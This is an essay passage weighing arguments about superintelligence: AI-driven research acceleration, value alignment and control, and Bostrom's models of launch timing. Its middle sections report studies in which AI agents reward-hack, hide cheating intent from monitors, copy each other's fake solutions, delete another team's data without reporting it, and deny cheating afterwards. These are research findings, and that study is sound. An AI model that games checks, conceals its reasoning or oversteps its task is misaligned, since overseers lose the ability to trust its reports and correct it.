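2. Better algorithms require experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows as before, researchers' output must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
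3. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. By now it may need to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about twelve times as fast, but such reports are weak evidence. When METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, though she calls it naive.

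### Reasons to expect less

One reason for doubt is that the speed-up in METR's own analysis falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. The blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling, the field should now be moving at four times its original pace, but each company has had only one doubling. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training later. The argument uses public scores, so it can't account for whatever METR saw in the evidence that Anthropic removed, but it explains the public figures at least as well as METR does.

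A different objection accepts that AI has helped but gives it less of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. This is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. He uses a model of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

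Progress doubles if labour and research compute both double, but rises by 46 percent if only labour doubles. Using calculations of this kind, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If these calculations are right, a government could slow the process by limiting the computing power that companies use for research.

Research has a long history of diminishing returns. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues showed in 2020 that keeping up the steady doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips continued to improve because companies kept hiring. AI could replace that hiring with copies of itself. Whether this produces an explosion depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research, and better software means proportionally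 more research, then each doubling of total effort takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. Each doubling takes 13 percent less time if r is 1.2, so progress keeps accelerating, and 15 percent more time if r is 0.8, so progress slows.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of one. Ege Erdil and two colleagues found in 2024 that it was below one for the chess program Stockfish and above one for some other software, with wide margins of error. The need for experiments raises the threshold. If research compute stays fixed and labour counts as in Greenblatt's model, r has to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to keep accelerating. Kelly's complaint about "thinkism" is therefore relevant even to research done entirely on computers. An explosion is still possible, since companies are adding chips quickly and better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. But a year of doubled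 progress is too short a record to show whether r is above the threshold for AI research.

### Observations that would settle it

Some of these disputes could be settled within a year or two. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should stay roughly at its new level. If Cotra's extrapolation is right, it should rise again, to three or four times the old rate, and other companies that use their own models heavily should speed up too. A company could separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips by holding its research compute constant for some months and giving randomly chosen teams weaker models. This would slow its progress somewhat, so it probably wouldn't run the experiment voluntarily.

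The argument between Kurzweil and Modis will take longer to settle. Much of AI's progress has come from rapid growth in computing power, which cannot outpace the supply of chips, electricity and money for ever. If Epoch's index keeps rising at the same rate after that growth slows, new methods will be driving progress, as Kurzweil predicts. If the index flattens, Modis will have been right about AI, at least until another method comes along. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor also bet a total of $20,000 on whether a computer would pass a strict version of the Turing test by 2029. In this version, judges try to tell the computer from a person in long conversations. A pass would show that AI can converse like a person, though not that it exceeds people at everything.

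To find out whether one developer is pulling ahead, evaluators would need to compare the strongest internal models at several companies, on the same tests and at the same time. A gap that stayed at a few months of progress would suggest gradual change, while a widening gap would be a warning of a sudden lead. Outsiders can currently compare only released models, so a company could build a large lead before anyone else knew.

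## Whether a superintelligence would share human values and stay under control

A superintelligence's effect on people will depend on what it tries to do and whether anyone can correct it. Optimists give four main reasons for confidence.

1. AI grows out of human culture. Kurzweil writes that it "will be us", and Goertzel expects the engineers who teach the first general AIs to pass on their values.
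2. Markets select for useful systems, because few customers will pay for one that harms them.
3. Greater intelligence brings wisdom, so a superintelligence would see more clearly than people what is worth doing. Yudkowsky believed this in 1998.
4. Many AI systems will check one another. Altman expected this when he co-founded OpenAI, and accelerationists still do.

Safety researchers reply that a system can understand human values without being motivated by them. A skilled swindler, for example, understands how trust works and uses that knowledge to rob people.

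### Understanding values and acting on them

This reply is strongest against the hope that intelligence brings wisdom. If the orthogonality thesis is right, getting better at planning need not make a system kinder. Optimists need another reason to think that a mind that recognizes what is good will also want it, and nobody has shown that this is true of machines.

This objection is weaker against the argument that an AI would learn human values from human culture. A language model learns what people admire and condemn from an enormous amount of writing, and developers then train it to behave like a helpful and honest character. This later training is meant to make the model act on human values as well as describe them, and it mostly works in everyday use. But the same writing is also full of liars, bullies and people who follow the crowd, and a model could learn to behave like any of them.

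Markets have a record of making products safer. In *Which Future?* (2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen points out that airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold in fifty years. His AI example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that soon picked up racial slurs from users. The embarrassment gave later companies a reason to develop training methods that prevent such behaviour.

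Nielsen thinks markets handle harm well when it falls quickly and visibly on customers, and badly when it takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with pollution. A hidden flaw in an AI's goals could cause both delayed harm and harm to people who aren't customers. Buyers also can't tell a model that cares about people from one that only acts as if it does.

However, the safety researchers' reply shows only that an AI can have good understanding and bad goals, not how often this will happen.

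### Hanson on descendants

Robin Hanson doubts that sharing present human values is the right test. He regards future AIs as humanity's descendants and expects their beliefs, attitudes and values to differ from ours, just as distant human descendants' would. In his view, people disagree about AI largely because some see it as "them" and others as part of a wider "us", so the real question is which descendants deserve our loyalty. He offered this division as an explanation for why specialists and superforecasters, after long discussions, still disagreed more about AI than about nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change.

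Hanson is right that no generation has controlled the values of later ones. Someone from 1700 would find much of modern life appalling, and hardly anyone now thinks that person should have had a veto over it. But human generations share bodies, childhoods and needs, which keeps their values within a fairly narrow range. Machine minds could vary far more. Some might have nothing anyone would recognise as a value, like a program that only copies itself, and calling such a program a descendant gives nobody a reason to be loyal to it.

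Hanson's question also does not change the forecast, since two people can agree that AI will probably displace humanity and disagree only about whether to mind.

### Amodei's objection to clean theories

Amodei doubts the forecast itself because he thinks instrumental convergence is too simple a theory to describe real systems. Developers train a model in millions of environments and have repeatedly been surprised by how it behaves in new ones.

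Häggström answers that nobody ever denied the complications. He also objects when Amodei describes the theory as the basis for predicting that AI will "inevitably" destroy humanity, because the theory is about what unaligned systems are likely to do. Amodei said in a podcast that if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" existed, everyone in Washington would know it. Häggström worries that this overlooks that a misaligned superintelligence might hide both its aims and its abilities, and he notes that existing models already show signs of the awareness needed to do so.

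Neither side can settle the matter by argument alone, because they disagree about how trained systems behave. Researchers can now study this behavior directly, at least in systems well short of superintelligence.

### How often current models cheat

Researchers have measured reward hacking better than any other misbehaviour. In reward hacking, a system gets a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the job. The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own test results in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test runs 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

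Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged across scenarios. The table also includes figures for Anthropic's models and Grok from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
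| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (Musk's SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

An optimist can fairly conclude that capable models don't have to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate, is also one of the two strongest public models. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers probably did not get low rates by training on the answers. The figures give slight support to the idea that more intelligent systems behave better, but companies train their models differently, and that may explain the whole gap.

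A pessimist can point out that an average rate of 0.8 percent over 25 scenarios could mean that the model cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. And if a company ran a million such tasks a day, even this low rate would mean 8,000 cases of cheating daily.

In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Kunvar Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. People would want a superintelligence mainly for problems they can't solve themselves, where honest success is least certain and checking is hardest. Thaman also found that simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88 percent, without making the agents less successful, so better-designed tasks can help as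 much as better models.

Cheating is also hard to detect by asking the model. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that five leading models had all cheated when it tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, describes agents that reason explicitly about fooling the grader, and that sometimes cheat even though their reasoning mentions an instruction not to.

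Such an agent understands a rule but isn't motivated to follow it, which is a small-scale version of what safety researchers warned about. People do this too, and a driver who knowingly speeds may still care a good deal about other people's lives. The lapses show that a model can know a rule and still break it, but not that the model is indifferent to people in general.

### Whether AI systems keep one another honest

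If AI systems are to check one another, the honest ones must have more influence than the dishonest ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents ran on six commercial models, but four-fifths used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code that treated test cases specially, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, or it could cheat by making its code produce the wrong answer needed to pass the test. Many agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work.

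| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had checked it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. A third of the agents that saw the rejected cheats cheated anyway. Cheating also carried over to new work in the same conversation, where 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

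Even in new teams, whose empty record offered no bad example, 33 percent of the agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the instructions, which defined code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the 68 agents that worked alone and read the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents that did not read it. No theory of convergent goals would have predicted so large an effect from one sentence. This supports Amodei's point that real systems are messy, although here the messiness made the agents less honest.

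Optimists can find encouragement in the effect of warnings. When the record held one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 did, and after two warnings, only 2 did. But warnings had to come early, because once the record marked a cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated even after a warning. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

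Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. That is an excellent result, but 84 honest runs can't rule out a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5 percent in the same situation, and the same model cheated in 4.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A model's honesty evidently depends on the setting, so a good score on one test is weak evidence of how the model will do on another.

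A pessimist can fairly conclude from the experiments that developers who test their models one at a time will miss some of what the models do in groups. The experiments are weaker evidence that the agents have hostile goals. All of them used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. An agent that copied the cheat may have thought it was allowed because it had been accepted.

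In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 AI agents worked on mathematical proofs and shared those that the checking software accepted. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fakes. The agents had solved 37 problems honestly, and they completed the remaining 34 with fake proofs in 27 minutes, according to the technology site tbreak.

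About 24 percent of the agents objected. They audited the false proofs, warned their peers, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks, but they could not block a proof. Optimists can point out that the objectors outnumbered the cheats and that developers could give them that power, though pessimists can answer that an AI able to overrule others needs supervision too.

How much protection several AI monitors provide also depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose three monitors each miss 10 percent of cheats. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same cheat only 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they are copies of one model and miss the same cheats, that figure is 10 percent.

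The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was also a case of reward hacking, because OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models had set no goals of their own. They were trying to complete a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. This is somewhat reassuring, but Omohundro's chess robot was dangerous because it, too, was pursuing a task that people had given it. The shutdown shows that OpenAI could stop these models, but it is little evidence that more capable ones could be stopped.

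The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the others. It suggests that agents probably found the message board where they swapped methods only if they were already looking for a way to cheat, so more honest agents may never have seen what was going on.

### Reading models' internal states

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model holds a value or only knows that people reward it for acting as if it did. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining what happens inside the network. In one small attempt, Vaid trained a detector to recognise the internal activity that appears when Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, reads that cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0, for an agent working alone, to 1, for an agent with explicit permission, agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted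 scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, and the model is much smaller than the leading ones, but the result fits the idea that acceptance works partly as permission. If it does, clearer rules might prevent a good deal of cheating.

An optimist can argue that detectors like this might catch a model whose reasoning is suspect even when its words and actions look fine, which early safety researchers had no way to do. A pessimist can answer that Vaid's detector looked for a single idea, permission to cheat, and that reading a superintelligence's goals would be far harder.

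Developers could also make these tools unreliable by using them carelessly. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers used a monitor to check agents' written reasoning for signs of cheating, then made its output part of the training reward. Under strong training, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. Monitors of internal activity might fail in the same way if developers trained models to avoid being flagged by them.

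### Nielsen on obedient superintelligence

Nielsen, who attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 but declined any further involvement, thinks humanity would be in grave danger even if all this work succeeded and every superintelligence did exactly what its user asked. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues roughly as follows.

1. A deep understanding of nature serves good and bad ends alike. Quantum mechanics helped to produce both modern electronics and nuclear weapons.
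2. A superintelligence would greatly speed up discovery. It might find "recipes for ruin", meaning technologies that are cheap and easy to make and could end humanity.
3. One company can train its system to refuse dangerous requests, but armies, rival companies and idealists will build systems with fewer limits, and other people will remove the limits from existing ones.
4. Sooner or later somebody will use what these systems find.

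As evidence for the last step, Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. It had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and its attacks killed dozens of people. A more competent cult would have killed far more, and Nielsen fears that superintelligence will provide that competence. States and companies that only want power over their rivals could be as dangerous as people who want the world to end.

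Nielsen thinks both sides of the usual debate can miss that a human user could do the same damage as a rebellious machine. People who find a machine rebellion implausible often dismiss the whole danger. People who fear one work on making AI obedient, which also makes it easier to sell. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a huge success, and that success helped start the race towards superintelligence. Nielsen believes that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made catastrophe more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

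Kurzweil's merger also would not remove the danger, because people with enhanced minds could discover and use the same technologies. The human control that company leaders promised in November 2026 would not remove it either, because it leaves open which humans would be in charge.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen compares aligning an AI to preventing fires by making matches safe. Societies leave matches as they are and protect everything around them, with safer materials, building codes and alarms. The United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014. He wants people to prepare for superintelligence similarly, by building defences and institutions outside the AI companies.

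The argument depends on attacks developing faster than defences, and nobody knows whether they would. A superintelligence could also design vaccines and repair software. Nielsen answers that discoveries can come as fast as the technology allows, while institutions limit how quickly a whole society can defend itself. This answer is convincing for defences that require new buildings or treaties, but less so for software, which companies can update within days.

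Nielsen's criticism of alignment research is harder to accept in full. People will probably need AI to help build the defences he wants, and they could not rely on it unless they had some way to make it do what they ask. He does not want researchers to abandon alignment, but he thinks they treat one part of the problem as if it were all of it.

Nielsen also sees a danger in his own remedy. Defences against fire, disease and nuclear weapons all rely on surveillance, which gives those who carry it out power over everyone else. He hopes cryptography can help, for example by letting inspectors verify a nuclear warhead without learning how it works. But he doesn't think anyone yet knows how to protect a whole society in this way without making it authoritarian.

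## Whether delay costs more than it saves

Two people can agree that superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether to delay it. A delay gives researchers time to make it safer. But about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing might save many of those who would otherwise die during the delay. How much their deaths count against a delay depends on whether people who don't yet exist count too. Nick Bostrom has analysed the question from two moral standpoints, 23 years apart, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

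### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom (2003) began *Astronomical Waste* by estimating the loss from delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars, and that each star could support ten billion people. On those figures, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed.

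In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed, though that goal might seem to favour advancing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could last one billion, it would lose 1 percent of its future to a delay of ten million years, but all of it to an existential catastrophe. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of about ten million years, and lowering it by one part in a hundred million would justify a delay of ten years. He wrote that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on astronomical waste, people who cite the paper now usually use the phrase to mean the loss of the whole future, not the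 loss from delay.

The argument assumes that possible people count as much as living ones and that distant lives count about as much as near ones. It also assumes that waiting makes the future safer, although a civilisation that waits can still destroy itself in other ways, such as nuclear war. Some readers distrust any argument that multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous numbers. Bostrom later calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he would feel extremely uneasy if politicians took this literally.

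### Counting only people alive now

A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, so it treats extinction as bad because it cuts their lives short, not because it prevents trillions of future people from existing. Bostrom (2026) adopts this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and asks when to launch superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal, where other writers had compared it to Russian roulette. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He also weighs the lives lost through delay against the risk of building superintelligence, which Andreessen had not done when he claimed that slowing AI would cause deaths.

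His simplest model allows two choices, to launch now or never. People have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

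(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit falls to about 33 percent. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. At a constant rate, the average remaining life is one divided by the rate, so m₀ is 1/40 and, in the 1,400-year case, m₁ is 1/1,400. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 33 to 67 percent in the 60-year case, but only from 97.1 to 98.6 percent in the 1,400-year case.

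The formula assumes that a life's value is proportional to its length, so a life of 1,400 years is 35 times as valuable as one of 40. Bostrom accepts that most people don't think this way, since few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. He also uses a curve from health economics in which value is proportional to length raised to the power of 0.74. This makes the longer life about 14 times as valuable, and the limit falls only to about 93 percent. But the curve comes from research on lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether it holds for a life of 1,400 years.

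### How long to wait

Developers can also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's next model, the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a constant fraction g each year. With r = −ln(1 − g), the launch time that gives people the most years is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If t is negative, launching at once is best in the model. Otherwise, waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the lives lost in the meantime. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and research removes a tenth of it each year. Another year of waiting then lowers the risk by about two percentage points. In the model, 2.5 percent of people die in that year, but a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so waiting causes the deaths of about 2 percent of people who would otherwise have lived. The gain and the loss nearly balance, so the best wait is only eight months, which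 brings the risk down to about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is 9.4 years, until it reaches the same 19 percent.

Very slow and very fast progress in safety research both favour an earlier launch. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best choice in the model is to launch at once if research removes 1 percent of the risk a year, because waiting achieves so little. The best delay is 3.9 years if research removes 50 percent a year, and only 1.7 years if it removes 90 percent, because the work is soon done.

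A similar rule shows why the 2003 and 2026 papers conflict. Someone who counts all future people cares mainly about the chance that humanity dies out during the wait, not about the share of living people who die. Suppose that nuclear war and other dangers make this chance 0.1 percent a year. If the risk from AI again starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, this person should wait about 29 years, until that risk is below 1 percent. The person-affecting answer was eight months, with the same assumptions about the technology.

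Bostrom's model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5 percent of the world's population dies each year, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent. The model spreads deaths evenly over people's remaining years, although most people die near the end of them. If the initial risk is 20 percent, using the actual death rate lengthens the best wait from eight months to roughly ten years. The simplification matters less if safety improves quickly, and it does not affect the 97 percent limit.

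Bostrom then adds discounting, which gives less weight to later years. At 3 percent a year, a year of life 23 years away counts half as much as one now. At that rate, 1,400 years are worth about 33 present years and 40 are worth about 18, so the risk limit for a choice between now and never falls from 97 to about 44 percent. The tables in the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how discounting and other additions change the best length of delay when research removes a tenth of the risk each year.

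| What the model includes | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Also a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also life twice as good after success | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also less value for each extra year | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A better life after success shortens the recommended wait, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, waiting would still be best in the model with discounting whenever the risk was above about a third, because people would want the best possible chance of reaching it. If life afterwards is good enough, discounting becomes a reason to launch earlier, since impatient people want the better years soon.

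Medicine could also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom gives the example of treatments, developed without superintelligence, that slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year delay would then harm people no more than a delay of under ten years does now. He runs the model with much lower death rates but does not estimate how likely such treatments are, an omission that some readers on LessWrong thought serious. Another reader favoured cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be an even better way to make longer waits worthwhile, but that it has been slow so far.

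### Quickly to AGI, then a brief pause

In the models so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it fully, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work. In his main scenarios, research at this stage removes about 30 percent of the risk in under four months and another 25 percent of what remains over the following year. After that, progress slows to 5 or 10 percent a year, and later to 2 percent.

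Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 50 percent, and research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year until then. The best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years, just long enough to get the fast gains in safety. Under Bostrom's assumptions, the risk would be about 39 percent when AGI arrived and about 20 percent at launch. If people could also speed up AGI, the best strategy in the model would be to build it immediately and pause for the same 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch five years sooner, but at a risk of about 26 percent, six points higher.

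This advice depends on the burst of safety progress, which is a plausible guess. Amodei similarly says that researchers could have learned little about alignment from the weak models of 2023. But the plan also assumes that an undeployed AGI can do little harm. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test environment, so a system can be dangerous before its release. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a system able to kill everyone might do so during the pause.

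Bostrom also considers what happens if researchers can test how dangerous the system is. The best plan is then to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. He allows for crude tests, but not for a system that recognises a test and behaves well until it is over, as some current models might.

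Delay is also possible only if someone is able to stop. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because it ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would be shorter than even the first burst of progress in Bostrom's scenarios.

A government moratorium could last longer, but it might exempt the military and push the work into secret programmes. An international ban might become permanent, and enforcing it might require oppressive surveillance. If chips and algorithms kept improving during either, AI could advance suddenly when the restrictions ended. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, so they are more a reason to design a pause carefully than evidence that a pause would do harm. His arithmetic also supports people who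 call for a ban, if they are right about the odds. Even in his simplest model, it is best never to launch if the risk is 99 percent and research cannot reduce it.

### Future generations and wider wishes

Critics object most often that the paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this and says he left that analysis for later work. One reader reran his model and found that even a little concern for future generations justified a much longer delay. He supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy would drop from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would drop from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

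Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on distant generations than on present voters. He had already told another critic that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may deserve a voice in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where representatives of several moral theories decide together.

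Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction. He imagined that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, but on a strict person-affecting view there is little wrong with it. The example is a convincing reason not to rely on that view alone, though it doesn't show how much weight future people should get.

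The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected instead that living people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that AI could help people understand the world. He also thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents who would delay superintelligence for their grandchildren's sake have grandchildren who would hurry it for their grandparents' sake.

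That covers living relatives, but not the wish for humanity to continue, which Bostrom leaves to the separate analysis of existential risk. Yet people alive now have this wish, so a view that counts their interests has reason to include it. If the wish is strong and widespread, the person-affecting case for speed is weaker than his tables suggest.

### Consent

A heart patient who chooses to have an operation risks only their own life, but launching superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who had refused. Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and finds the omission shockingly elitist. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's people, but not unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

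Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, though the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of Americans is consistent with his view. He calls it paternalism to answer that people are confused about what they really want, and he rejects such paternalism when pursuing longer lives means accepting a large chance that everyone dies.

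Kulveit made a related criticism, that the surgery comparison lets a planner make the patient's decision. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final choice, and that an analysis of the risks can inform that choice. He also expects processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate to decide the outcome, so he thinks it is worth knowing which way to nudge them. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't entitle a company to act on the result.

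A majority vote also raises a problem of consent, because people who are dying have not agreed to a delay either. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose than the young and comfortable. A healthy majority could vote for a delay of decades that a sick minority would not live through. Still, failing to rescue people is different from exposing them to a new danger. The distinction matters in medical ethics, where a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even to save that patient's life.

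### Who would get the extra years

If society gives priority to the worst off, Bostrom argues, the best launch date is even earlier. But the worst off gain only if the treatments reach them, and his model gives the same long life to everyone who survives. If instead a tenth of the survivors got 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average would be 176 years. Launching would then still raise average life expectancy at any risk below about 77 percent, but nine people in ten would be accepting that risk for no benefit. If only one survivor in a hundred benefited, the limit would fall to about 25 percent.

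Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and individuals may gain more than others, but his paper does not examine this. When he discussed ordinary longevity medicine with readers, he noted that expensive treatments might not make much difference worldwide. The same could be true after a successful launch of superintelligence, unless it also made the treatments cheap and their owners were willing to share them.

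In a footnote, he says that x can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. Under the simple model, it would then be worth killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Hardly anyone would accept this trade, so a rise in average life expectancy can't be enough to justify a launch. The model also leaves out fates worse than death. One reader feared that a few powerful people would control an obedient superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

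### Whether Bostrom has changed his mind

The paper shocked Häggström, who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Bostrom ended his 2014 book by calling this humanity's principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". The 2026 paper adopts a different moral standpoint, but it doesn't withdraw that claim, say that the danger is small, or welcome machines as humanity's successors.

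Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view should emphasise speed, because living people might die of old age before the benefits arrived, and should balance that against the risk of extinction. His later paper adds numbers to this argument. He calls it a partial analysis and says it does not by itself support any particular policy, which suggests that his emphasis has changed more than his views.

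Häggström calls the disclaimer a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it when challenged. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to study first. His criticism has some merit, because parts of the paper go further than the disclaimer allows. In the conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that this holds only if future people don't count. In one version he writes that it is "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong version he writes only that this is "plausible". He also told LessWrong readers that the companion analysis, which would focus on minimising existential risk, "might never get done".
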